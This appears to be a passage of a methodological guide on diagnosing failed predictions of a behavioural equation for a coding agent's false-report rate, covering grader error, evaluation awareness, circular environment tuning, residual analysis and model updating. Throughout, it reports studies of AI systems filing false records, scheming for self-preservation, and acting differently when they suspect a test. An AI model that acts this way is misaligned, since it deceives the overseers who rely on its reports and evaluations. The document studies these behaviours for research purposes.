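For the coding agent, T is the claim that the equation holds in X. A₁ is the assumption that the grader is accurate, and A₂ is the assumption that the deadline text puts the agent under a deadline. C is the clause "other things being equal", meaning that nothing else in X systematically works against the deadline. E is the claim that the experimental conditions were as intended, for example that the right version of the agent was run. If the prediction fails, we can conclude only that at least one of T, A₁, A₂, C and E is false.

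Probability theory can divide the blame more finely. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens:

P(h after the failure) = P(h) × (1 − a) / (1 − a × P(h))

Here P(h) is the probability, before the test, that the equation is right about X, and a is the probability that all the auxiliary assumptions hold if the equation is right. Suppose the researchers start with P(h) at 70% and a at only 60%, because nobody has checked the grader or the deadline text. The failure then lowers the equation's probability to 48%. The less they trust the auxiliary assumptions, the less a failure lowers that probability.

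The formula assumes that the failure was certain to occur if any of the hypotheses was false. This gives too much weight to faults in the test, since most of them would not produce this particular pattern of counts. For instance, a fault that lowers the rate in every condition can't explain why the predictions failed only in the deadline conditions. Researchers can therefore assess each possible fault by working out what pattern it would produce.

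### Sampling noise

Chance alone would produce a miss of 4.9 standard deviations about once in a million tests if the runs were independent, but they often aren't. If the researchers wrote 10 prompts for each condition and ran each one 20 times, an odd phrase in one prompt affects 20 runs. Treating such dependent observations as independent is a mistake that Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, calls "pseudoreplication". Lazic found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

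A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the variance is 2.9 times as large and the standard deviation 1.7 times as large. The two deadline misses shrink to about 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations, so the evidence is weaker, but chance is still a poor explanation. Errors in the fitted weights widen the range further.

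A large miss is also more likely when more conditions are tested. If the equation is right, the chance that it misses at least one condition by two standard deviations or more is about 17% with four conditions and about 84% with 40. Researchers who notice the worst miss among 40 should run that condition again and use only the new runs to judge the size of the miss, because a miss that was partly due to luck will usually be smaller the second time.

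Repeating the whole experiment is a simple way to check that a result is stable. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, studied when seven open-weight language models break the obligations of a task, for instance by submitting a false record. They ran every configuration three times and called an effect stable only if all three runs agreed in direction. When they replaced an honest filing rule with one that led to false records, the mean rate of distortion rose from 1.2% to 24.8%. Even so, more than a quarter of the 35 combinations of model and scenario gave inconsistent results across the three runs.

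### Grader error

The grader is often another language model, and it makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity s is the share of false reports that it flags, and its specificity c is the share of honest reports that it passes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the relation between the true rate r and the recorded rate, which in this notation is

recorded rate = s × r + (1 − c) × (1 − r)

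A grader with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity records a true rate of 18.2% as 18.0%, because its misses and false alarms almost cancel. The same grader records a true rate of 2% as 3.8%, so grader error can nearly double the measured rate in one condition while barely changing it in another.

Grader error could explain the results in X only if the grader failed mainly under deadlines. At a specificity of 98%, it would have to miss about 82% of false reports in the deadline-only condition and 69% in the condition with both factors. Those rates are high, but this could happen if deadlines make the agent write terse reports that are hard to judge. People can settle this by grading a sample of transcripts from all four conditions without knowing which condition each came from.

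Solving the relation for r gives a corrected estimate:

r = (recorded rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates s and c from cases that both people and the language model have labelled.

The formula's denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies any error in s or c.

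These numbers may differ for another AI system. Fiedler had Mistral Large grade two smaller language models' answers to biology questions. J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. In one of the subjects Fiedler studied, correcting the scores with the same s and c for both models gave a ranking that looked certain but was wrong. Researchers who test a behavioural model on a new agent should therefore check the grader on that agent's own transcripts. Järviniemi and colleagues gave their graders a specific description of the behaviour in each environment and refined the instructions until they rarely disagreed with the graders.

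### Factors that the AI system missed or disbelieved

When a factor does not reach the AI system, its effect disappears while the other effects remain. X shows this pattern, since the deadline raised the rate of false reports only from 4% to 5% without the goal and from 11% to 13% with it.

Meehl describes the same problem with people. An experimenter tries to make students anxious by telling them that they failed an exam. A strong student may not believe it, or may feel angry at the marker instead, while a weak student may be used to failing. In these cases, the experimenter has followed the plan without making the student anxious. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own study. They do not know how well the language models' beliefs about whether an action would work matched what the environments were meant to convey, and they see no clear way to measure this.

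A manipulation can also change more than the factor it is named after. Qi and colleagues tested whether telling a language model about the evaluation changes its behaviour. In one set of scenarios, however, some versions of the notice described a compliance or record-accuracy review instead. Mean distortion in that set rose from 10.7% to 15.2%, but the researchers concluded that this comparison did not isolate the effect of disclosure.

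In X, the researchers can search the transcripts for mentions of the deadline and, in a separate batch of runs, ask the agent when the report is due. They can also move the deadline to the first line of the instructions. If false reports then rise to about 18%, the agent had probably overlooked the deadline in the earlier runs.

A result is harder to classify when the agent reads the deadline but decides that it does not matter. The equation sets D to 1 whenever the instructions stress a deadline, regardless of what the agent thinks of it, so here the equation has made a wrong prediction and the test is valid. If the researchers had defined D as the agent's belief that it is short of time, the same result would mean that the test was faulty. They need to settle the definition before the test, because otherwise they can choose whichever one avoids counting the result against the equation.

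### Awareness of being tested

An AI system may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight language models it examined represent evaluation and deployment differently at some layers. This finding does not show that the difference affects the models' behaviour, so other studies have told systems about the test and measured how their behaviour changed.

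*Value Leakage* (2026) examines how language models' values bias their answers. Adding a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias. The paper treats this as evidence that hidden awareness of being evaluated had not caused the bias, since the note should have no effect on a model that was already aware. The argument holds against full awareness, but the note could still have turned a faint suspicion into certainty. Qi and colleagues found a weaker effect. In their main comparison for false records, disclosure lowered mean distortion from 32.4% to 25.4%, and nearly all the decreases were inconsistent across the three runs.

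A system's awareness that it may be in a test is particularly awkward for a behavioural model when that awareness depends on the same factors the model uses to predict behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues analysed the Claude 4.5 systems, which voiced suspicion most often among the systems whose reasoning they could read. Goal conflicts and threats made such remarks more likely, at most roughly doubling the odds, and oversight and efficacy had effects of similar size. The fitted weight of a factor may therefore combine its direct influence on behaviour with its influence through suspicion, and the share of each could change in a new environment.

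If the deadline in X looks staged, it could make the agent suspicious and so more honest. Telling the agent that it is being tested would reveal little, because the rate of false reports, 10 in 200 runs, can hardly drop further. Removing whatever details the agent mentions as suspicious in its reasoning, and seeing whether the rate rises, would be more useful. A lack of such remarks is only weak reassurance, since developers often release summaries of the reasoning, which may omit them, as *Value Leakage* points out.

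### A changed AI system

The agent in X may not be the one the researchers fitted the equation to. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) made hourly checks for more than four months on 189 endpoints, the addresses through which customers use hosted language models. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the endpoints.

Their method sends the single letter "x", requests one token (a short unit of text) in reply, and records the log probabilities that the system assigned to the most likely tokens. The log probabilities vary between identical requests, partly because the hardware processes other requests at the same time, so the test compares averages from two periods. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many language models, return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient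 Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) detects changes without them by finding prompts whose answers shift sharply after even a tiny change to the model.

A detected change may not affect false reports, so the researchers also need to rerun the original environments. If the deadline still raises the rate there as much as before, a new version of the agent cannot easily explain the failure in X. The researchers should run both sets of environments in the same week, with the same system prompt, tools and sampling settings.

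### Leakage between fitted and test data

Leakage occurs when information about the test cases influences the fitting. It usually makes a behavioural model look better than it is, so it cannot explain the shortfall in X, though it can explain why the equation seemed reliable beforehand. If the earlier held-out prompts were near copies of the fitted ones, the results on them showed little about how well the equation predicts behaviour in new situations, and X may be the first demanding test of it.

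Leakage shows up as a held-out score that drops when researchers remove the near copies. It can also occur without copying, when researchers look at test results while deciding which factors to include. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) recommends fixing the criteria in advance or using one set of data to choose an analysis and another to test it.

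### Circular analysis

The fitted data may also be misleading because of how researchers built the environments. Järviniemi and colleagues had to tune their environments because the first versions typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour at all. They explain how such tuning can create a false effect:

1. Researchers build an environment in which the AI system faces a threat of discontinuation, and it behaves well.
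2. They change the wording and details repeatedly, with the threat always present, until the system misbehaves.
3. They remove the threat and leave everything else alone.
4. The system misbehaves less, and they conclude that it was trying to preserve itself.

The conclusion does not follow, because some decline was likely anyway. Suppose threats have no effect on average, and the log-odds of misbehaviour in a typical version are −4. The researchers select a version whose log-odds are −2 with the threat, a rate of 11.9%. Of the two-point increase in log-odds, one point comes from details that encourage misbehaviour generally, and the other from the way this version's wording happens to combine with the threat text. Removing the threat removes the second point, so the log-odds fall to −3 and the rate to 4.7%. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which cases selected for an extreme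 result tend to be less extreme when something about them changes. More runs of the selected version would not help, because its rate with the threat really is high and not a result of sampling error.

Järviniemi and colleagues tried each modification on randomly chosen combinations of factors, aiming to raise the average rate across combinations, and also chose the language models for these trials at random. This makes it less likely that an environment suits one setting of a factor or one AI system in particular. They believe this makes their comparisons between factors sound, but say it is difficult to assess how well these precautions worked.

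Neither precaution makes the environments more natural. The researchers still selected them for producing unsanctioned behaviour, and the systems may have behaved differently than they would in ordinary use, for example by role-playing more. Other experiments suggest that this difference can be large. When researchers varied incentives for scheming in four realistic settings, such as opportunities for self-preservation, agents almost never schemed by default. The highest rate was 3%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in one setting. Prompt snippets written to encourage agency and goal-directedness could produce high rates, but snippets taken from the prompts of production agents rarely did. Removing a single tool could cut the rate from 59% to 7%, and greater oversight sometimes increased scheming. An equation fitted to the runs with purpose-built snippets would probably predict far too much scheming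 in production.

The same problem could explain the results in X. If the researchers tuned the original three environments with the deadline always present, the weight of 1.5 would be too high, and an untuned environment would show a smaller effect. The prediction would still be wrong, but the cause would be the data used to fit the equation. The researchers' records of building the environments should show whether they tried each change in all four conditions.

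### Can auxiliary assumptions excuse any failure?

Someone determined to defend the equation could always blame another assumption. Quine wrote that people can hold on to any statement "come what may" if they change enough of their other beliefs. The philosopher Larry Laudan replied that being able to keep a belief this way doesn't make it reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reply incomplete, because Quine thought the rules of good reasoning were open to revision too. But people arguing over 200 runs of a coding agent will normally accept the same statistical methods, so Laudan's reply is enough for their purposes.

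Astronomers made the same kind of excuse for Newton's theory in two cases, and it was right in only one. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that the theory predicted, they blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, and the search led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. They also blamed an anomaly in Mercury's orbit on an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan, but it did not exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained the anomaly. Both excuses were reasonable to propose, and searching for the planets showed which one was right.

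Researchers should test an excuse for the equation in the same way. If they say that the agent overlooked the deadline, making the deadline more prominent should raise the rate of false reports, and if it does not, they should drop the excuse. An excuse with no testable consequence is ad hoc. Researchers should also limit how many excuses they try, because if each of ten false excuses has a 5% chance of passing its test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. They can reduce this risk by listing the checks before they see the results.

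Successful predictions need the same checks. Meehl lists ten factors that obscure the evidence for theories in areas such as personality and social psychology, and estimates that about half make poor theories look good. Researchers who investigate only failed predictions will correct errors that make their equation look wrong and miss errors that make it look right. In X, the 8 false reports in the condition with neither factor are close to the predicted 9.5. But the grader described earlier, with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, would record 7.5 on average if the true rate were only 2%, and more than half of those would be honest reports that it had misjudged.

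Suppose the researchers complete all these checks in X, in the matching conditions as well as the failing ones, and find nothing that could explain the shortfall. They then raise their probability that the auxiliary assumptions hold from 60% to 95%. By Gershman's formula, the same failed test now lowers the equation's probability from 70% to about 10%, whereas before the checks it lowered it to 48%.

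## Finding which part of the model is wrong

After the checks in X, there is only about a 10% chance that the equation holds there, but the checks don't show which part is wrong. Much of it may be right, since the intercept and the goal weight predicted both no-deadline conditions almost exactly. Before changing anything, researchers should therefore look for the faulty part, starting with the pattern of the residuals.

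### Patterns in the residuals

When one part of an equation is wrong, it produces its own pattern of misses. The patterns are clearest in log-odds, because the equation adds its terms on that scale. The table shows the misses (observed minus predicted log-odds) that four different faults would cause, followed by the misses in X.

| Fault | Neither | Deadline only | Strong goal only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
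| Baseline too high by 1 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Both weights double their true size | 0 | −0.75 | −0.5 | −1.25 |
| Deadline weight too high by 1.3 | 0 | −1.3 | 0 | −1.3 |
| Missing interaction of −1.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.3 |
| Observed in X | −0.2 | −1.4 | −0.1 | −1.4 |

A wrong baseline shifts the predictions for every condition by the same amount. A wrong scale, with all the weights too large or too small by the same proportion, produces errors that grow with the prediction. A wrong weight affects only the conditions in which its factor is present, and a missing interaction affects only those in which both of its factors are present.

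X fits the pattern of a wrong deadline weight. Refitting the equation to the counts from X gives a deadline weight of about 0.2, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 0.7, while the goal weight stays close to 1. The rate falls short of the prediction by 13 percentage points with the deadline alone and by 25 with both factors, which could be mistaken for a scale error or a missing interaction. In log-odds the two misses are equal, so the data give no reason to add an interaction between deadline and goal. An interaction can't be ruled out, because its 95% interval runs from about −1.2 to 1.1.

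The old weight of 1.5 may still be right for the three original environments. If so, using one deadline weight for every environment is wrong, and the equation needs an interaction between the deadline and some feature of X. Researchers can easily check this by fitting the deadline weight separately in each original environment. If the three weights are 0.2, 1.5 and 2.8, X's weight is within the range of the original environments, and the average of 1.5 hid the variation. If all three are close to 1.5, X probably has some feature that the others lack.

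*Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) provides a real example of a scale error. The researchers compared two neural networks that predict how people choose between gambles, one trained on a laboratory dataset and the other on a much larger online one. To find where the networks disagreed, they regressed the difference between the two predictions on features of the gambles. Basic features, such as payoffs and probabilities, explained only 12% of the variation in the difference. Adding simple comparisons, such as which gamble had the higher expected value and by how much, raised this to 49%.

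The networks disagreed most when one gamble was clearly better. Nearly all laboratory participants chose it, while online participants split more evenly. Thomas and colleagues corrected the laboratory network's predictions for the online data by adding two parameters. They assumed that 28% of the online participants guessed, and they multiplied the log-odds for the rest by 0.62. A prediction of 95% then becomes 76%, but a prediction of 60% only falls to 55%. The mean squared error on the online training data fell from 0.0269 to 0.0149. On the laboratory test data, the same adjustment raised the error from 0.0053 to 0.0143, so it describes the online participants and not people in general.

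Misses with no visible pattern may be noise, or they may come from a factor the equation leaves out. *How can I assess the sufficiency of the functional part*, in NIST's statistics handbook, recommends plotting the residuals against every variable in the equation and every other available variable, including some that nobody expects to matter, such as the day of the measurement. For the coding agent, the variables might be the length of the code, the number of failing tests and the date of the run. A trend in one of these plots is a good reason to run another experiment, but it doesn't prove that the variable is the cause.

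Repeated runs help separate noise from a missing factor. NIST's *How can I test whether any significant terms are missing or misspecified* describes a test that estimates the noise in two ways. One estimate, σᵣ, comes from the spread of repeated measurements under identical conditions. The other, σₘ, comes from the distance between the average result in each condition and the fitted equation's prediction. If the equation is complete, the ratio σₘ²/σᵣ² should be close to 1. A much larger ratio suggests that a term is missing or has the wrong form.

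The same idea works for yes-or-no outcomes, using the binomial formula to calculate the variation expected by chance. In X, the agent filed 22 false reports in the condition with only a strong goal. Suppose these came from 10 prompts with 20 runs each. If the prompts differed only by chance, the number of false reports per prompt would have a standard deviation of about 1.4. But if two prompts produced nine each and the other eight produced four in total, the standard deviation would be 3.6, and the variance would be nearly 7 times that expected by chance. Something about those two prompts would then have a large effect on false reporting, even though the total of 22 is close to the predicted 23.8.

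### Separating errors from noise in large datasets

With four conditions, researchers can inspect every residual. With thousands, they tend to start from the largest ones, which is often a mistake. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, explain why and propose an alternative. Let f(x) be the true value in situation x, g(x) the behavioural model's prediction and y the observation, which equals f(x) plus noise with variance σ². On average,

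(y − g)² = (f − g)² + σ²

The researchers want to know f − g, the behavioural model's real error, but they can observe only y − g, which includes the noise. The largest noise terms become more extreme as the number of situations grows. If the noise is normally distributed, the largest of 100 noise terms is typically about 2.7 standard deviations from zero, and the largest of a million is about 5. The behavioural model's real errors have no comparable reason to grow, so the situations at the top of the list are increasingly there because of noise.

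Scientific regret minimization replaces the observations with the predictions of a flexible predictor f̂, such as a neural network trained on the same data. The network learns from many similar situations at once, which averages out much of the noise. Researchers then look for the largest differences between f̂ and g, which Agrawal and colleagues call smoothed residuals. "Regret" refers to errors on cases that were predictable. On average,

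(f̂ − g)² = (f − g)² + 2(f − g)(f̂ − f) + (f̂ − f)²

The last term is the network's own squared error, and the middle term depends on how its errors relate to those of the behavioural model. According to Agrawal and colleagues, the network is a better critic than the raw data when, on average,

2(f − g)(f̂ − f) + (f̂ − f)² < σ²

More data reduces the network's error but leaves σ² unchanged, so the inequality should hold once the dataset is large enough. Nobody can check this directly, because f is unknown. Agrawal and colleagues instead used the network to look for errors in the behavioural model once the network predicted better than that model.

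That practical rule also excludes a network that merely copies the behavioural model, since a copy can't predict better than the original. The inequality alone would allow such a network, because f̂ would equal g and the left side would be negative. But every smoothed residual would be zero, so we would learn nothing from the comparison.

### The Moral Machine case

Agrawal and colleagues tried the method on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars that cannot avoid killing someone. They used 15,226,477 decisions in which people chose between two groups of pedestrians. Their starting equation assigned a value to each of 20 types of character, including doctors and dogs, and added up the values in each group. It also included a penalty for making the car swerve and another for pedestrians who were crossing illegally.

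This equation had 22 weights, while the neural network had more than 3,000 parameters. The equation predicted held-out dilemmas better when both were fitted to little data. With a large dataset the network was more accurate (76.8% against 75.6%), so the equation was missing something systematic.

The largest raw residual came from a dilemma in which a car was heading for four people and could swerve into a dog and three cats. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 participants chose to kill the people. The equation had predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 similar dilemmas, and in all of them between 11.3% and 25.5% of participants chose to kill the people. The 99.4% figure was therefore probably an artefact, and changing the equation to fit it would have made the equation worse. The dilemma still had the largest raw residual in every later round of revision.

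The largest smoothed residuals came from dilemmas between a person crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally, where the car had to swerve to save the person. In one of these dilemmas, the equation predicted that 70% of participants would kill the person, while the network predicted 27% and the true figure was 30%. In the equation, the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally had together outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues added a principle that people take priority over animals, whatever the other circumstances.

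Another group of large smoothed residuals involved old and young pedestrians. The designers of the Moral Machine had deliberately varied six contrasts, including these two, so Agrawal and colleagues added all six to the equation. They then repeated the process three times.

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Starting equation | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| With the six contrasts | 76.0% | 0.823 |
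| With further contrasts, such as pregnant women against others | 76.4% | 0.825 |
| With two-way combinations of contrast, crossing signal and swerving | 76.4% | 0.829 |
| With three-way combinations | 76.8% | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 |

The gains look small, but the final equation matched the network's accuracy with weights that a person can read. A standard statistical search did less well. It started with all two-way and three-way interactions between the original features and discarded the weak ones, ending with 181 features, an accuracy of 75.8% and an AUROC of 0.819. A person reading the dilemmas could see at once that people take priority over animals, but the search could not have found this principle because expressing it takes an interaction of about twenty of the original features.

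Agrawal and colleagues had chosen the new terms after studying the data, so they tested three of their findings in preregistered experiments with 2,086 new participants. In one experiment, participants chose between saving a dog and saving a person. In all 18 comparisons, they were less willing to save the person when he was a criminal than when he was a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. In one setting, 65% saved the criminal and 89% saved the ordinary man. This supported a separate term for criminals, since participants did not give them the full priority over animals that they gave other people.

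Another experiment concerned the choice between saving a child and saving an old person. Agrawal and colleagues predicted that adding one adult to each side would matter only if the child's side was crossing illegally, because people excuse children but not adults. Three of the four expected effects were statistically significant, and seven of the eight comparisons where they expected no effect were not. In the Moral Machine data, however, adding adults made participants less likely to save the child's side when it was crossing illegally, while in the new experiment's supplementary results it made them more likely to do so. The columns in those results may be swapped, but if they are correct, the experiment contradicts the explanation that people excuse children but not adults.

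The remaining experiment had the clearest outcome. It tested whether, when there is no crossing signal, people give less benefit of the doubt to pedestrians they value less. All four expected effects appeared, and none of the four comparisons expected to show no difference showed one.

### When the flexible predictor fails too

Scientific regret minimization relies on a network that predicts well in the situations under study. This is a serious weakness when the model has failed out of distribution, because a network trained on the old data may fail in the new situations too. In the study by Thomas and colleagues, networks trained on either a large online dataset or a laboratory dataset did much worse on the other dataset than on their own. The network trained on the online data also had a higher error on the laboratory training data than a random forest, a simpler method, trained on the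 same online data.

Flexible predictors can also be less reliable than simple equations after a shift. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, collected data from 44 groups of people who had stated how much money a given lottery was worth to them. They fitted economic equations and machine-learning predictors to some groups and tested them on others. When the training and test data came from the same group, the machine-learning predictors were usually slightly better. To compare performance across groups, they divided each error by the lowest error that any of their methods achieved when fitted to the test group itself. The 95th percentile of this ratio was 2.62 for a standard economic theory and 6.42 for a random forest.

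The difference almost disappeared when Andrews and colleagues compared only groups that had seen the same lotteries. The flexible predictors' errors therefore seem to have come more from unfamiliar lotteries than from unfamiliar people. A new environment for an AI system is more like an unfamiliar lottery than an unfamiliar person. If a network trained on the three original environments agreed with the equation about X, this would show little more than that both had been fitted to the same data.

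Training the network on runs from X would help but could require many runs. A simpler option for researchers who study AI systems is to run the same prompt again, which was not possible for the Moral Machine. Averaging m independent runs reduces the noise variance to σ²/m, so for a few hundred situations the averages can serve as the critic. A network is more useful for deployment records, where thousands of different situations occur once each. Agrawal and colleagues grouped the residuals and named the missing principles by hand, a step that language models can now attempt.

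### Changing one feature at a time

Even noise-free residuals would show only that the deadline weight is wrong in X. To find out what about X weakens the deadline's effect, researchers have to change the situation itself, preferably one feature at a time.

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* shows how such changes can identify the faulty step in a theory. The theory comes from research on human choice. It holds that buyers first decide what kind of purchase they are making, for example a treat or a practical necessity, by comparing it with past purchases. This then determines how much attention they give to quality and price:

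value = a × quality − b × price

For a treat, a should be large relative to b, and for a practical purchase it should be small. In the experiment, 12 language models recommended either a standard or a premium version of each of 100 products. A sentence before each question suggested either a treat or a practical purchase, for example by saying that a shopper looking for a chef's knife was paying with a gift card or from an ordinary bank account.

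All 12 systems chose the premium version more often when the sentence suggested a treat, on average more than twice as often. These choices fit the theory, but the premium version was always both better and more expensive, so the researchers could not tell from them whether the sentence had changed the weight given to quality, to price or to neither. They therefore ran two more sets of questions. One raised the premium price in steps, up to double, and kept the descriptions fixed. The other varied the described quality of the premium version and kept the prices fixed.

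The theory did badly in these tests. It predicts that suggesting a treat will make a system less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. The researchers could measure this for 10 of the systems, and both shifts occurred in only 26% of the combinations of system and sentence type, close to the 25% expected if each direction were random. Both shifts went the wrong way in 12% of combinations. All of the systems responded to price and quality in the sensible direction, so they were not choosing erratically. Doubling the ratio of the premium price to the standard one lowered premium choices by 15 percentage points on average.

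The tests gave more support to the part of the theory about kinds of purchase. When eight example purchases preceded the question, changing them all from practical purchases to treats raised premium choices from 49% to 74%. The suggestive sentences also had their largest effects on products that were neither obvious treats nor obvious necessities, as the theory predicts. A revised theory for language models could keep the idea that they sort purchases into kinds, but it would need a different explanation of how the kind affects the choice and why the results depend on the wording. Descriptions of the shop produced both predicted shifts in six of the ten systems, while reasons for the purchase did not produce both in any.

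The same approach works for X. Suppose the deadline weight is close to 1.5 in each of the original environments, where the deadline is an hour away and nobody checks the report. In X, the deadline is on Friday and a colleague will rerun the tests. If the distance of the deadline explains the failure, moving it to an hour away should raise the rate of false reports in the deadline-only condition from 5% to about 18%. If the colleague's check explains the failure, moving the deadline should leave the rate at 5%, and removing the check should raise it to about 18%.

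Researchers also need to test each change without a deadline. For example, removing the colleague might make the agent less honest in general, raising the rate from 4% to 12% without a deadline and from 5% to 15% with one. The gap between the two conditions would still be only about 0.3 in log-odds, so the colleague would affect the baseline and not the deadline weight. Researchers who tested only with a deadline would see the rate triple and could mistake that for support for the explanation.

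Changing one feature at a time can also miss a cause. Perhaps a distant deadline and a watchful colleague are each enough to cancel the deadline's effect. Bringing the deadline closer or removing the colleague would then not restore the effect in X on its own, and researchers might wrongly rule out both explanations. They can guard against this by also testing the opposite changes in an original environment, where moving the deadline to Friday or adding the colleague would each weaken the effect and show that both matter.

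### Relearning only the changed parts

*Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) presents DAAISy, an algorithm for this kind of diagnosis. It applies to an agent whose internal workings are hidden and whose behaviour has changed, for example after an update. The behavioural model is a list of rules that state, for each action, what must be true before the agent can perform it and what becomes true afterwards.

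Their example is a rover that collects rock samples. Under the old rules, it can take a sample whenever its battery is at least half full. After an update it needs a full battery, so mission planners who don't know about the update will plan for samples it cannot collect. The algorithm finds the change in four steps.

1. It compares the old rules with a few observations of the updated agent and marks every rule that conflicts with them.
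2. It looks for abilities that the agent has lost. These are hard to observe, because an agent doesn't attempt what it can no longer do. The algorithm therefore requires examples in which the agent reached its goal in as few actions as possible. If the old rules allow a shorter route, the agent has probably lost an ability, and the algorithm marks all the rules for the first action at which the two routes differ.
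3. It treats the marked rules as unknown and keeps the rest. For each unknown rule it considers three possibilities: a given condition must be true, must be false or plays no part.
4. It asks what would happen if the agent performed a certain action in a certain state, which the agent answers by running a simulator. The algorithm chooses questions to which the remaining possibilities give different answers, and it discards those that turn out to be wrong.

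A useful question is whether the rover can take a sample with a half-full battery. The old rules predict that it can, but the updated rover fails, so the rule about the battery must have changed.

Nayyar and colleagues tested the algorithm, DAAISy, on six standard planning problems, with a single observed sequence of ten actions in each. When half the rules had changed, DAAISy needed far fewer questions to reach the same accuracy as an earlier algorithm that learns all the rules from scratch.

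| Problem | Rule entries | Questions from scratch | Questions with DAAISy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 20 | 15 | 6.5 |
| Blocksworld | 52 | 40 | 11.4 |
| Rovers | 402 | 316 | 61 |

The number of questions rose with the number of changed rules, so the method saves the most questions when few rules have changed. It is less thorough than starting again, because it doesn't check rules that the observations did not contradict, though it always finds the right answer for the rules it marks. In two of the problems, the results were nearly perfect with up to 40% of the rules changed. When all the rules had changed, accuracy could be as low as 50%, while the earlier algorithm eventually learned every rule correctly.

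The algorithm works only in symbolic planning problems, where the observer sees the complete state, each action always has the same result and the list of possible conditions is known in advance. None of this holds for a language model. One failed attempt is enough to answer the question about the rover's battery, but one honest report from the coding agent is very weak evidence, since the chance of getting one is 95% if the true rate of false reports is 5% and 82% if the rate is 18%. In 50 runs, researchers would expect two or three false reports at the lower rate and about nine at the higher rate, which is usually enough to tell the two rates apart. A more serious obstacle is that the cause may be a feature that nobody listed.

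The strategy still applies to the coding agent. Researchers can keep the intercept and the goal weight, treat the deadline weight as unknown, and choose runs for which the rival explanations predict different rates. This saves few runs with two factors, but it could save many with the 12 factors in the study by Järviniemi and colleagues. Like the algorithm, the strategy cannot detect a wrong weight if its factor never varies. If the equation had a weight for human oversight, and every run in X had the same level of oversight, researchers who kept that weight would be relying on one they had never tested in X.

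## Changing the model in steps

The diagnosis of X pointed to the deadline weight, but researchers could correct the predictions there in several ways, from adding one number to every prediction to writing a new equation. A larger change can remove more kinds of error, but it requires estimating more numbers, so it needs more data and is more likely to fit the noise in the failed test. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a review of 70 papers on medical prediction, finds three commonly recommended types of change: recalibration, which shifts or rescales all predictions together; re-estimation, which fits the weights again; and extension, which adds something new to the equation. According to the review, recalibration is often enough when the new data differ little from the old.

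### From the smallest change to the largest

In the table below, L is the log-odds from the old equation, −3.0 + 1.5D + 1.0G, and K is 1 when a colleague will rerun the agent's tests. The other letters are numbers or curves that researchers have to estimate.

| Change | New log-odds | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the equation | L | 0 |
| Shift the baseline | L + a | 1 |
| Rescale | a + cL | 2 |
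| Re-estimate the weights | b + w₁D + w₂G | 3 |
| Add a factor and an interaction | b + w₁D + w₂G + w₃K + w₄DK | 5 |
| Add a hidden variable | b + w₁D + w₂G + vz | 4, and a z for each case |
| Use a curve | b + f(hours left) + w₂G | 2, and the shape of f |
| Replace the structure | A different equation | Varies |

**Shifting the baseline** needs only enough runs to estimate an overall rate. It is the wrong correction if the equation already accounts for the change in the average. *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) describes an equation for predicting death after a brain injury. The death rate was 24% in the original data and 34% in the new data, but the best shift was almost zero (−0.01) because the new patients' ages and symptoms accounted for the difference.

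**Rescaling** needs cases with both low and high predictions, since otherwise a change of scale looks the same as a shift. Neither a shift nor a rescaling by a positive number can change the order of the predictions, so neither can correct the order in X. There, the old equation predicts more false reports with only a deadline (18%) than with only a strong goal (12%), but the observed rates are in the opposite order (5% and 11%). *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a guideline for medical researchers, warns that simple updates are difficult when the effects of individual factors have changed. It also tells researchers to measure how well the old equation predicts the new data before they update it.

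**Re-estimating the weights** needs runs in which every factor varies and the behaviour sometimes occurs. If the agent filed no false reports in X, the runs there could not show which factors matter. Re-estimation also discards what the earlier environments showed about the relative strength of the factors, which matters when the new dataset is small.

**Adding a factor** requires data in which that factor varies separately from everything else. A colleague checks the report in every run in X and in none of the original runs, so the existing data can't separate the colleague's effect from that of any other difference between the environments. Nieboer, Vergouwe and Ankerst (2016), in *Improving prediction models with new markers*, studied the equivalent problem in medicine, where doctors have measured a new marker in only a few patients. Re-estimating all the coefficients along with the new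 one led to overfitting, in which the equation fits chance features of the sample. Estimating fewer coefficients reduced the overfitting. Combining the old and new patients, with estimates in place of the missing marker values, worked well in all their scenarios. Researchers studying AI systems can often do better by rerunning the original environments with the new factor added.

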